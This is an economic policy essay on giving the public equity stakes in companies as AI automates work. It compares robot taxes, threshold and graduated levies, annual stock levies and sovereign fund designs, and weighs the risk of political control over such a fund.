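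A tax on each task also requires officials to know how many tasks each company has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect payroll records, purchase records and audits to give a good enough estimate. They add that the damage grows with the square of the gap, so a tax that closes half of the gap removes three quarters of the damage. This is a fair reason to tolerate a rate that is somewhat too high or too low, but not errors about which companies automate, because taxing other companies does not change the decisions of those that do.

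The gap depends on displaced workers losing income. If they recover all of it, the gap disappears, and if they move to better-paid jobs, companies automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider falling wages, owners who spend some of their profits in the industry, and new companies entering the market. None of these removes the problem under the conditions they consider realistic.

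The model leaves out trade with other industries and countries, and it has not yet passed an empirical test. It implies that profits fall as layoffs spread, but US profit margins reached a record in 2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that such losses would require faster and larger displacement of workers than has happened so far, and they present the trap as a danger rather than a description of today's economy.

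### A tax on profit relative to pay

Irwin and colleagues list several forms of robot tax: higher corporate taxes, a levy triggered by layoffs due to automation, the loss of tax deductions for automation equipment, lower taxes on wages, and taxes on the gains of automation's owners. The layoff levy and the loss of deductions require officials to identify automation.

In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018), the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider suggested an extra tax on companies whose profits are high relative to what they pay their employees. The tax would replace some of the wage taxes that the government loses when machines do the work. It is the closest precedent for a test based on a single company's accounts, although it would collect cash rather than shares.

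The ratio of profit to pay measures nearly the same thing as the labor share. If value added consists only of pay and profit, the labor share is 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the ratio. A labor share of 30% corresponds to a ratio of 2.33.

The company in the earlier example starts with pay of 45 and profit of 15, a profit-to-pay ratio of 0.33. If it replaces 30 of pay with its own AI at negligible cost, the ratio rises to 3. If it rents AI for 28 instead, the ratio rises to only 1.13. If it doubles its profit by raising prices, without automating anything, the ratio still rises to 0.67. The tax therefore has the same flaws as the labor share, though it handles losses better because a company without profit owes nothing.

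Companies could lower the ratio in ways that have little to do with keeping workers. They could pay executives larger bonuses, move profit to a foreign subsidiary, or buy a business with a large payroll. Suppose a software company with profit of 70 and pay of 20, a ratio of 3.5, buys a cleaning company with profit of 2 and pay of 40. The combined ratio is 72/60, or 1.2, though nobody's work has changed. A tax office could assess each business separately, but it would have to divide shared costs and profits between them, as with the search company and its AI.

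### Two thresholds

The incentives become much stronger if a small change in a company's accounts can give the public a large stake. Suppose the law gives the public 5% of any company with a labor share below 30%. A company worth $10 billion has a value added of $2 billion and pays its employees $602 million, so its labor share is 30.1%. If it cuts its payroll by $3 million, the share falls to 29.95% and its owners lose $500 million.

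The owners would accept this only if the automation increased the company's value by enough to make up for the stake. A stake of *s* requires an increase of at least *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 5.3% in this case, or $526 million. If investors value the company at 20 times its yearly profit, the automation would have to add more than $26 million a year to profit. A project that added $10 million a year would leave the owners worse off, even though it made the company more productive.

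A company just below the line has the opposite incentive. If its payroll is $598 million, its labor share is 29.9%. Paying its managers a $2 million bonus out of profit raises the share to 30% and saves the owners $500 million. If the test covers a single year, the company needs to pay the bonus only once.

The law would not change the behavior of companies further from the threshold. A company with a labor share of 60% could automate a little without crossing it, and one at 25% already owes the full stake, so it could automate the rest of its work without owing more. A company that has to cross the threshold anyway might as well automate as much as it can at once.

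The second threshold is the Sanders bill's line at $200 million of AI sales. Crossing it would cost the owners of a $4 billion company a 50% stake, worth $2 billion. By the same formula, the company's value would have to double to $8 billion to make up for this loss. If its value rises in line with sales, it needs $400 million of AI sales before its owners are as well off as they were at $199 million.

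A company that expects to double its sales within months would probably cross the threshold anyway. One that grows by 10% a year would need more than seven years to do so, so its owners might prefer to turn customers away. They could also charge less for the AI and more for advice or training that doesn't count as AI. The threshold discourages sales of AI regardless of how customers would have used it.

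Korea's automation credit has a threshold too. A small company that grows past the limit for its industry gets back 3% of its equipment costs instead of 7%, so it loses $40,000 on $1 million of equipment. Companies that belong to a large group don't count as small, which makes it harder to keep the higher rate by splitting up. An equity levy would need a similar rule. However, the amounts at stake in Korea are too small to show how companies would respond to a loss of $500 million or $2 billion.

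### Stakes that rise gradually

A graduated schedule avoids the sudden loss. Suppose the public's stake is half a percentage point for every point the labor share is below 40%. A company at 30% owes a 5% stake, as before, but one at 39.9% owes only 0.05%.

For the $10 billion company, each further point now costs the owners about $50 million. At a valuation of 20 times yearly profit, that is equivalent to losing about $2.5 million a year. One point of the company's labor share is $20 million of yearly pay, so it would replace that work with AI on its own computers only if the AI cost less than $17.5 million a year. At that price, the stake adds about 14% to the cost of AI, roughly three times the highest tax rate that Rebelo and colleagues recommend for robots.

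A gradual schedule also makes measurement matter for more companies. With a threshold, a one-point error affects only companies near the line. With a gradual schedule, it changes the value of the shares this company owes by $50 million at any level below 40%. The manager's bonus becomes less profitable but is still worthwhile, since an extra $20 million of pay in the year that counts saves the owners $50 million. Averaging over five years would make such a bonus more expensive, but the company would then owe shares for automation it had carried out years earlier.

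A badly designed schedule can make growth unprofitable. Suppose the stake under the Sanders bill rose evenly from zero at $200 million of AI sales to 50% at $2 billion, and investors valued each company at 20 times its sales.

| AI sales | Company's value | Public stake | Value left to other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $4 billion | 0% | $4.00 billion |
| $1 billion | $20 billion | 22.2% | $15.56 billion |
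| $1.9 billion | $38 billion | 47.2% | $20.06 billion |
| $2 billion | $40 billion | 50% | $20.00 billion |

The last $100 million of sales makes the company $2 billion more valuable but leaves its other owners about $56 million poorer, because the higher percentage applies to the whole company. Income taxes avoid this problem by applying a higher rate only to income above a certain amount. A levy could likewise take, for example, half of a company's value above $4 billion. A company worth $4.1 billion would owe shares worth $50 million, and its owners would keep half of any further gain. The levy would still fall heavily on growth, and officials would need an accurate value for each company.

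### When a one-time levy changes nothing

In theory, a government can take shares without affecting any decision if it takes them once, without warning, and on the basis of facts that companies can no longer change. The owners would be poorer, but nothing they did afterward would change what they owed. Korinek and Lockwood show that this kind of tax on existing wealth is efficient, and that a steady consumption tax implicitly includes one, because people pay it when they spend what they already own.

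They nevertheless set it aside as a practical policy. Owners can object that it is expropriation, and a government that has taken shares once will be tempted to do so again. The temporary robot tax has the same weakness. If investors expect a second levy, they will invest less today, even if the government never imposes one.

The Sanders levy applies only once to each company, but its $200 million threshold would stay in force. The levy might come almost as a surprise to a company already above the threshold when the law is first proposed. Anyone who founds an AI company later knows that the company will have to give up half its shares if it succeeds, so the levy works like a tax on starting one.

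The bill requires a company to match every new share it issues with one for the public fund, which adds a continuing cost. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion after the levy, with half belonging to the fund, and it needs $100 million from new investors for a project. The new investors must receive shares worth $100 million, and the fund must still own half the company, so the old owners avoid a loss only if the project adds at least $200 million to the company's value, twice what it costs. If the company pays for the project from its own profits instead, the fund bears half the cost and receives half the gain, so the owners benefit from any project worth more than $100 million. The rule would therefore be hardest on young companies without profits, because they depend on new investors.

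A levy based on automation could avoid such effects if the law used only labor shares from years before anyone proposed it. No company could then reduce the stake it owed by hiring people or paying bonuses. But the stake would reflect past automation, often done without AI, and a company that later replaced most of its workers would owe nothing more. If the stake depends on future automation, companies will have a reason to change both how much they automate and how they report it.

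## Taking shares without measuring automation

A government can avoid these incentives by taking the same fraction of shares from every large company, whatever it sells and however few people it employs. Companies then gain nothing by timing bonuses or renaming their software. Nobody has to separate a search company's AI business from the rest of it, but steel mills and supermarket chains also have to give up shares.

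### A slice of every company, every year

In March 2021, Sam Altman proposed a plan of this kind, the American Equity Fund, in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of the land's value in dollars. The fund would pay every citizen over 18 each year in dollars and shares.

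Altman didn't say how high the valuation threshold should be. His estimate of the payment counts all US companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and $30 trillion of land. He expected both to double in value within a decade, and the tax to lower their value by 15%. That leaves 85% of $160 trillion, or $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on this raises $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults (Altman's figure is $13,500). More than a third of the money would come from land.

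To give the public a one-time stake of 5%, a company must issue 5.3% more shares, and for a stake of 50% it must double the number. If the levy is annual, each new batch dilutes all the older shares, including the public's. At 2.5% a year, private owners keep 97.5% of their stake each year. After ten years they have 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, of it left, and the public has 22% of the company.

The table shows the public's stake at four yearly rates if it never sells a share.

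| Yearly levy | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 36% | 78% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 53% | 92% |

At Altman's rate, the public would own most of every large company after 28 years. Avi-Yonah (2026) objects in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that a yearly levy could dilute private owners completely, and that it would be strange to collect one in years without profit. Altman's plan partly avoids the first problem because citizens would receive some of the shares directly and could presumably sell them.

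In *A Wealth Tax on Corporations’ Stock* (2021), the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman propose the lowest rate in the table, a yearly tax of 0.2% on the stock of all listed companies based in the G20 group of large economies and of private ones worth more than $1 billion. A company could pay in cash or in new shares, which the government would sell. The tax would raise about $180 billion a year from listed companies, including about $60 billion in the United States. The 1% of Americans with the highest incomes own about 30% of listed shares but pay about 21% of all taxes, so even a flat rate would fall mostly on the rich.

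Saez and Zucman describe their tax as a slow socialization of ownership, but it would be one only if the government kept the shares. If the government sells them, private investors own the whole company again, and the public has cash instead of shares.

Share prices would drop as soon as investors expected the tax. Saez and Zucman estimate the drop at 5%, because the tax would take 0.2 points of the 4% a year that investors want, and 0.2/4 is 5%. By the same reasoning, Altman's figure of 15% seems too low. A share that pays $4 a year is worth $100 to someone who wants a 4% return, but only $4/0.065, or about $62, to someone who also expects to lose 2.5% of the share every year. The price would fall by 38%. If land prices fell by as much, the yearly payment would be about $9,800, unless the economy grew faster than Altman assumed.

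A yearly levy also rewards companies for shrinking. Suppose a company worth $10 billion borrows $4 billion and pays the money to its shareholders. Its shares are now worth $6 billion, so a 2.5% levy falls from $250 million to $150 million. Altman thinks this incentive to pay out money instead of investing it is a bigger problem than companies moving abroad. Saez and Zucman suggest taxing corporate bonds as well, so that borrowing wouldn't lower a company's total bill.

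Many of the owners who bear a broad levy are ordinary savers. Santens, in *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?*, proposes that companies with more than $100 million in revenue or market value issue 1.5% in new shares each year. The government would sell the shares gradually and pay every legal resident about $365 a month, or $4,380 a year. Santens assumes that a typical retirement account holds 60% of its money in shares, so it would lose 0.9% a year. The payments would cover that loss on savings of up to about $487,000. A higher rate doesn't change this break-even point, because the loss and the payment rise together. But the calculation spreads the loss over many years, and someone who retired and sold just after the law passed would bear most of it immediately because share prices would have fallen.

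### A stake in place of the profit tax

US companies rarely pay the full corporate tax rate. The rate was 35% in early 2017, but companies paid about 23%, as the economist Dean Baker noted in *Instead of taxes, make corporations give the government stock* (2017). Congress then cut the rate to 21%. In a later article for CEPR, a think tank he co-founded, Baker reported that companies paid less than 13% of their profits in 2018 and 2019. A small part of the gap exists because other countries tax some of those profits, but Baker attributes most of it to loopholes. He points out in *If We Tax Share Buybacks, Can We Also Tax Stock Returns?* that profit also depends on accountants' judgments, such as how fast a machine wears out. The labor share depends on these judgments too.

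The CEPR article therefore proposes taxing shareholders' gains. Suppose the total value of a company's shares rises from $10 billion to $10.5 billion in a year in which it pays $300 million in dividends. Its shareholders have gained $800 million, and a 25% tax on that gain is $200 million. If the company makes 60% of its sales in the United States, it owes 60% of that tax, or $120 million. Anyone could check the figure from public data. But share prices also rise when interest rates fall, so a company could owe a large tax after an ordinary year. The article also has no rule for years when the share price falls.

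Baker also argued in 2017 and 2026 for taking shares instead. Baker's *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* proposes requiring all companies to turn over a non-voting stake equal to the tax rate, so a 25% tax becomes a 25% stake. The shares would earn the same dividends as any others, and the company would have to buy them back on the same terms. *How Trump's Sovereign Wealth Fund Could Solve a Tax Problem* (Bankman and Gergen, 2025) also suggests replacing the corporate income tax with non-voting shares.

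The exchange changes little for a company that pays the full 21%, because its owners keep $79 of every $100 of profit before and after. If a company currently pays 13%, its owners keep $87, so dropping to $79 cuts their income from it by about 9%. The owners of companies that avoid the most tax therefore lose the most.

The table compares what the public gets from a 25% profit tax and from a 25% stake that replaces it.

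| What the company does | Profit tax | Non-voting stake |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $100 million and pays it all out | $25 million | $25 million |
| Earns $100 million and reinvests it | $25 million | No cash, but a quarter of any rise in the company's value |
| Earns $100 million but books $40 million of it in a tax haven | $15 million | A quarter of the whole $100 million, as dividends or higher value |
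| Loses $100 million | Nothing, and less tax later | A quarter of the fall in the company's value |
| Never earns a profit, then sells itself for $1 billion | Nothing from the company | $250 million |

The third row gives the best argument for shares. A share in the parent company is also a share in its subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, so moving profit there doesn't reduce what the public owns. As Baker puts it, a company could cheat the government only by cheating its own shareholders.

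Some companies do cheat their shareholders, though. A founder who controls a company can take a large salary instead of dividends, or have the company buy services from another business the founder owns. A fund without votes would have to rely on other shareholders or the courts to stop this, and a family company may have no other shareholders. Foreign companies are also harder to cover. If the fund owns a quarter of a German carmaker's American subsidiary, the parent can move profit to Germany, where the fund owns nothing, by charging the subsidiary more for parts.

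The two systems treat losses differently, but the difference is smaller than the table suggests. Avi-Yonah, drawing on Baker, compares the profit tax to a partnership in which the government already bears part of a company's losses, because the company can subtract them from later profits. If it loses $100 million this year and earns $100 million next year, it pays no tax in either year. If the company fails, the government stops sharing its losses because there are no later profits to reduce. The government then collects no tax, and a fund's shares become worthless.

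Avi-Yonah adds that a shareholding government doesn't have to realize a loss, because it can wait for the price to recover. Waiting helps only if the price does recover, and until then the fund is worth less whether or not it sells.

The timing of the revenue matters most for young companies. Suppose investors expect a company to earn nothing for nine years and $10 billion a year after that. At a required return of 8%, the company is worth about $62.5 billion today, and a quarter of it is worth about $15.6 billion. A 25% profit tax that never changed would have the same present value, but the government couldn't sell that future revenue today, and a later Congress could cut the rate. If the public holds shares, it owns a claim on the expected profit now and can sell it to someone willing to bear the risk. However, a profit tax applies automatically to every company founded later, while a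 stake requires each new company to hand over shares.

### Buying an index

A government can also buy shares. *Social Wealth Fund for America*, from the People's Policy Project, proposes that the US government gradually build a fund of stocks, bonds and real estate. Every adult would own one share, which they couldn't sell, and receive a yearly dividend. Such a fund could buy a stock index, meaning a small piece of every listed company in proportion to its value.

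Owners sell to the fund willingly and at the market price, so they have nothing to avoid and no reason to sue. But the purchase also takes nothing from them, so the public gains only what the shares earn above the cost of the money used to buy them. If the government borrows $1 trillion at 4%, it pays $40 billion a year in interest. US shares cost close to 40 times their yearly earnings in 2026, according to another of Baker's articles for CEPR, so $1 trillion buys about $25 billion of yearly earnings. The fund gains only if earnings grow.

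Baker also warns that public purchases would raise the price of AI stocks, which he already considers a bubble, and let their billionaire owners sell at a good price. This is a fair objection to a fund that buys shares, but not to Sanders's levy, which would pay the owners nothing.

A column in Jewish World Review objects more generally that the government already gains when AI raises productivity, because it taxes profits, wages and capital gains. Buying AI shares while running a deficit, the column argues, means borrowing to bet more on the same outcome. This objection depends on tax revenue growing in step with the economy. But most federal revenue comes from labor, so if AI raises profits and holds down pay, much of the tax base won't keep up, and shares would make up some of the difference.

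A federal fund would also need its own law. Arnab Datta, of the research group Employ America, writes that only one federal agency, the Development Finance Corporation, has explicit authority to invest in equity. The agency made little use of that authority because budget rules treated each investment as a grant, as if none of the money would come back.

### Companies without a share price

A levy that takes a fraction of a company doesn't require anyone to know what the company is worth. If a private company gives the public 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones, the public owns 5% of it, whatever its value. Saez and Zucman consider this a main advantage of payment in shares. Officials need a valuation only to apply a threshold, to accept cash instead of shares, or to tell citizens what their fund contains. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (June 2026) pointed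 out that a donated stake in OpenAI would have no agreed market price until the company listed its shares.

Altman would let private companies with revenue above $1 billion postpone the levy for a limited number of years. At 2.5% a year, a company that listed after five years would owe about 12% of its shares at once. A company that stayed private for a long time could pay in cash, which would again require a valuation.

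Tax officials could estimate a private company's value from similar listed ones. If listed competitors are worth five times their sales, a private company with $2 billion of sales is worth about $10 billion. This method works better for a supermarket chain than for an AI developer, which may have few listed competitors and no profits. If a company's sole owner wants no partners, Saez and Zucman suggest that the government record a growing claim and collect it when the owner sells.

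Owners could also name their own price. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes a system in which an AI developer would declare what its model is worth, pay a yearly fee on that value, and have to sell at that price to anyone who wanted to buy. With a 2.5% fee, a developer that declared $6 billion for a model worth $10 billion would save $100 million a year, but a buyer could get the model for $4 billion less than it is worth. Taiwan ran a system like this for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer. The threat of a forced sale works only if the government has the money to buy and is willing to use it.

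Different classes of a private company's shares also carry different rights. Suppose investors hold preferred shares that entitle them to the first $5 billion if the company is sold, and the public has 10% of the common shares. If a buyer pays $6 billion, the common shareholders divide $1 billion and the public gets $100 million, less than 2% of the price. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's rule prevents this by giving the public the same mix of shares as everyone else. Baker's non-voting shares would need a similar guarantee. Otherwise, a company could create a new class of shares with higher dividends and give the public none of them.

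Later share issues reduce the public's percentage, but not necessarily the value of its stake. Suppose a fund owns 5 of a company's 100 shares, and the company is worth $10 billion. The company sells 25 new shares to investors for $2.5 billion. The fund's stake drops from 5% to 4%, but the company is now worth $12.5 billion, so the stake is still worth $500 million. The fund loses value only if the company issues shares for less than they are worth, for example to its founders or to employees who would have accepted less pay.

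The Sanders bill would give the fund a free share for every new share a company issues to others. That protects the fund's voting power but is more than the fund needs to preserve the value of its holdings. A fund without votes would need only a rule against companies selling new shares for less than they are worth.

### Moving abroad and going to court

Santens calls his levy inescapable because dilution lowers the value of shares even if their owner moves to Monaco. But the company itself can move, so Altman would base liability partly on the share of revenue that a company earns in the United States. Saez and Zucman would prefer all G20 countries to act together, since companies based there make up more than 90% of the world's stock market value. A company listed in a tax haven with 80% of its sales in the G20 would pay four fifths of the normal rate, or 0.16%.

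A country could act alone in the same way. If Toyota makes 20% of its sales in Germany and Japan has no such tax, Germany could charge Toyota 0.04% of its stock value. Saez and Zucman propose that Germany collect this through its corporate income tax. In practice, then, foreign companies would pay in cash, and the fund would get no shares from them.

In the United States, there is a legal dispute over whether the levy seizes property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect opponents to argue that it is also a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. If two states had equal populations but one had ten times as much taxable stock, the rate in the other would have to be ten times as high. No government could run a stock levy that way. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider the scope of this requirement far from certain. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach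 The Left*, they describe their levy as an excise tax, which Congress doesn't have to divide by population.

The oyster-shell case, which they also cite, is mainly relevant to the first dispute. The Supreme Court considered the shells "ordinary articles of commerce", which describes shares in a large listed company better than shares in a private start-up. The case doesn't settle the second dispute, because Maryland imposed the tax in that case and the rule on direct taxes binds only Congress.

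The risk depends on how the levy is designed. Saez and Zucman would let companies pay in cash or shares, which makes the levy look much more like an ordinary tax. That choice means little for a levy of half a company, because hardly any company could pay half its value in cash. A small levy on all large companies also looks less like a seizure than a large levy on a few companies, though no court has ruled on either.

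### Profits unrelated to AI

A broad levy takes shares even from companies whose profits don't come from AI. It also takes part of the ordinary return that investors require. Suppose investors want 8% a year and every new company must give the public a quarter of its shares, in addition to existing taxes. The company then has to earn 10.7% for its investors to receive 8%, so they would not fund a factory that would earn 9%. They would still fund it under a tax on economic rent alone.

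This effect is much smaller if the stake replaces a profit tax, as Baker proposes, because that tax already discourages the factory. It is also smaller if the levy applies only once, to companies that already exist. Korinek and Lockwood prove in an appendix that such a levy can replace a continuing tax on capital income and leave people better off. The government takes capital worth as much as all the future taxes it gives up, then holds and invests it, much as a public fund would. The proof assumes that everyone can borrow freely and that nobody fears a second levy.

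Critics of public ownership ask why the government should hold shares at all. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues for separating control of companies from sharing their profits, and describes taxation as the standard way to share them. A tax brings in cash immediately and doesn't require the government to manage a portfolio. RadicalxChange replies that tax-funded payments last only as long as they are politically convenient, while ownership is harder to take away. The case for shares is therefore stronger where taxes are easy to avoid or profits are far off, and weaker for an established company that pays tax on steady profits.

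Taking shares in so many companies can be defended on the grounds that nobody knows which of them will keep the profits from AI. The bank that replaces 5,000 employees saves $450 million a year after paying $50 million for software, and the developer, cloud company and chipmaker together earn $15 million from that sale. The table compares the public's share of the yearly profit, in millions of dollars, if the public owns half of the AI companies or 5% of all the companies involved.

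| Who keeps the savings | Half of the AI companies | 5% of every company |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | 7.5 | 23.3 |
| The AI companies, which raise the price to $400 million | 182.5 | 23.3 |
| The bank's customers, through lower fees | 7.5 | 0.8 |

The broad stake earns the same in the first two cases, so nobody has to predict whether the bank or its suppliers will keep the savings. It earns almost nothing in the third, but then the public gains as customers. The narrow stake earns far more if the AI companies keep the savings. It would also be larger in total. Santens's figures imply that large US companies are worth about $96 trillion, so a 5% stake in them would be worth $4.8 trillion, compared with $7 trillion for the fund Sanders proposes.

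A broad fund is still exposed to an AI bubble, because eight technology companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500. If those eight lost half their value and nothing else changed, an S&P 500 index fund would lose at least 20%, while a fund limited to AI companies could lose about half.

Taking shares in all of a country's companies also isn't enough if the profits go abroad. Britain could take 5% of every British company and still own no part of an American AI developer that sells to all of them. Britain couldn't easily make the developer issue shares to it, but it could buy them through a world index fund.

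## Political control of the fund and its companies

A fund that owned 5% of every large company, or half of every AI company, would be one of the most powerful shareholders in the world. Politicians might steer its investments, for example by having it buy a failing factory in a district they need to win. The government might also use the fund's votes to influence companies, perhaps to keep that factory open. And because the state would profit from the companies' shares, it might regulate them less strictly. A safeguard against one of these dangers may not prevent the others. For example, even if the fund's managers never spoke to a politician, the finance ministry would still want AI profits to keep rising.

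### Politicians who choose investments

*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), by Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar, covers more than 2,600 investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. It reports that funds with politicians in their governance were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. The funds with politicians also tended to buy into industries where share prices were already high relative to profits, and prices in those industries fell relative to profits over the next year. For example, if the price of shares fell from $20 to $18 per dollar of yearly profit, a fund's investment would lose a tenth of its value if profits stayed the same.

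The pattern doesn't prove that politicians caused the poor timing. Some governments create a fund to develop the home economy, and such a fund would probably have both politicians on its board and many domestic investments.

Public pension funds in the United States allow a fairer comparison, because state laws passed decades ago often determine how many officials sit on the board. Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh found in *Political Representation and Governance* (2018) that funds with more state officials on their boards earned less on private equity, which mostly means stakes in unlisted companies. The officials were relatively well educated in finance, so a lack of financial knowledge did not explain the lower returns. Some of their weak investments looked politically convenient, and results were worse where the finance industry had given more in political contributions.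 Boards dominated by members elected by public employees also did worse than average, but by less, and mainly because those members had less financial experience. A law requiring financial expertise would therefore help with the elected members' weaker results but not with the officials'.

Malaysia's 1MDB shows what can happen when a politician has unchecked control of a fund's money. Najib Razak chaired the fund's board of advisers while he was both prime minister and finance minister. The fund borrowed billions of dollars, and the US Justice Department concluded that officials and their associates had diverted more than $4.5 billion. Some of it paid for luxury homes, a yacht and a Hollywood film. Najib went to prison in 2022 for crimes involving a former 1MDB subsidiary.

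An equity levy leaves less room for such schemes than a fund that borrows to buy assets, because the law specifies which companies hand over shares and the fund starts with no cash to divert. The risk grows once the fund receives dividends and someone has to decide how to use them.

### How Canada and Norway keep politicians at a distance

Canada's parliament created the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board in 1997 to invest the pension contributions of workers and employers. It now manages more than C$700 billion, according to an article from the Hoover Institution. Its directors are chosen through an independent process meant to favor expertise over party ties. The board, not the government, appoints the managers, sets investment policy and oversees pay. The law also keeps the fund's assets separate from the government's budget.

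The rule for changing these arrangements may matter most. At least two thirds of the provinces, with two thirds of the population, have to agree to an amendment, so a federal government that wanted the fund to rescue a carmaker could not rewrite the law with its majority alone. The United States has no obvious equivalent, because Congress can change any ordinary law that an earlier Congress passed.

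In Norway, parliament passes the law that governs the sovereign wealth fund, the finance ministry writes its investment mandate, and the central bank, Norges Bank, buys the shares and votes them. The mandate limits the fund to 10% of the votes in almost any listed company, which prevents it from controlling a company. The fund invests only abroad, so there is no temptation to use it to prop up Norwegian employers.

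An American AI fund could copy the cap but not the foreign investments, because many of the leading AI companies are American. It would hold shares in companies that employ Americans, lobby American legislators and donate to American politicians' campaigns.

### Norway's ethics rules and American technology companies

Norway's fund also avoids some companies on ethical grounds. Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics examined companies and made recommendations to Norges Bank's executive board. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*, the board then decided whether to exclude a company, place it under observation or try to influence it as a shareholder.

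In August 2025, Norway's oil fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar because the company's bulldozers were used in the Palestinian territories. The US government publicly expressed concern. The Council on Ethics planned to look next at technology companies that did work for the Israeli government, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025)). Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg worried that the Caterpillar sale had set a "template". Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) estimated that up to $230 billion of technology holdings, or about 11% of the fund, were at risk of being sold.

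On November 4, 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethics rules. The Labour government needed votes from the conservative opposition to pass the suspension, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025). Under the interim rules, the council still passes information about companies to Norges Bank but no longer advises the bank to exclude them, as the council's *Annual Report 2025* explains.

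Three days after the vote, the government appointed a committee to review the rules, and the committee delivered its report on October 15, 2026, according to its official page, Regjeringen's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). The committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, proposed making much of the interim arrangement permanent. The council would assess companies but not recommend a measure, and Norges Bank would normally try to change a company's conduct before excluding it. The fund would continue to publish which companies it excludes and why (NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026)).

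The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, because large exclusions could limit the fund's choices and reduce its long-term returns. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance has warned that this would weaken the fund's climate requirements in practice (Tveitdal, 2026, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*).

Schjerva (2026) worries about the consequences for technology companies in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are We Rewarding the Bully in the White House?"). Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad and diversified without a company, which would make the largest companies "too big to exclude". It would also have to consider how a company's home country might retaliate, so a government would need only a believable threat of tariffs or visa restrictions to protect its companies. Companies from small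 countries would have no such protection. *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, had made a similar objection to the suspension itself.

The government has not settled the matter. When the report came out, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said it would go through a hearing process before the government made a proposal. Much of the early debate was about the committee's plan to allow investment in some makers of nuclear weapons. The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes Labour needs for its budget, attacked the report, while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed greater freedom for the fund (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

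Norway's fund owns a small part of each company and does not try to run any of them. But parliament changed the fund's ethical rules when they could have forced it to sell its most valuable shares. Tollersrud (2026) asks in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* ("More Business, Less Ethics?") whether a welfare state that depends on the fund's returns can still maintain high ethical standards. A country that paid its citizens from the returns on AI shares would face the same question.

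However, the episode is only partial evidence that states protect companies they own shares in. Norway does not regulate Microsoft or Amazon at home, and it was responding to both American pressure and the possible loss of returns, two motives that are hard to separate.

### The commission in the Sanders bill

The fund in Sanders's bill would be harder to insulate from politics, because one of its purposes is to steer companies. Sanders told reporters that voting shares would let Americans "prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives," according to Roll Call.

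An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists provided by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Senate majority leader would write the lists for the chair and for the members who represent labor, AI expertise and public safety or national security. The speaker of the House would write the lists for the vice-chair and for the members with experience in privacy and in managing large funds.

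The U.S. Senate summary describes the names on these lists as bipartisan, but the bill doesn't require that. For five of the seats, the leader writing the list only has to consult a committee's chair and its most senior minority member. If one party held the White House and both houses of Congress, its leaders would write all seven lists. The party could fill no more than four seats with its own members but could give the other three to independents who agree with it.

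The rules on personal conflicts of interest are stricter. Commissioners and their spouses could not hold shares in the companies covered by the levy. Nobody could join the commission within two years of working for one of these companies, and former commissioners would have to wait five years before taking a job at one.

Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The law on the Federal Trade Commission protected its members in the same words, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill (National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Congress can no longer stop the president from firing members of such commissions at will if they exercise executive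 power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*.

The ruling probably removes the bill's main protection against presidential control. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the Court treated the central bank differently in a second decision that day. Defenders of the bill could argue that a fund resembles a central bank, or that voting shares is not an executive power, but both arguments are weaker because the commission would be part of the Treasury and would use its votes to pursue public policy. A president who could dismiss commissioners would still have to choose their replacements from the lists, though the threat of dismissal might be enough to influence sitting commissioners.

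The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but it would not be required to seek high returns. It would place as many representatives on each company's board as the fund's shares allow, and these representatives could pursue the commission's goals even at the expense of the company's profits. Shareholders can normally sue directors who knowingly sacrifice the company's interests, but the bill would rule out such suits. The American Action Forum worries that other directors would go along with the government's representatives for fear of retaliation, and that suppliers would compete for "the best relationship with the White House" instead of offering the best product.

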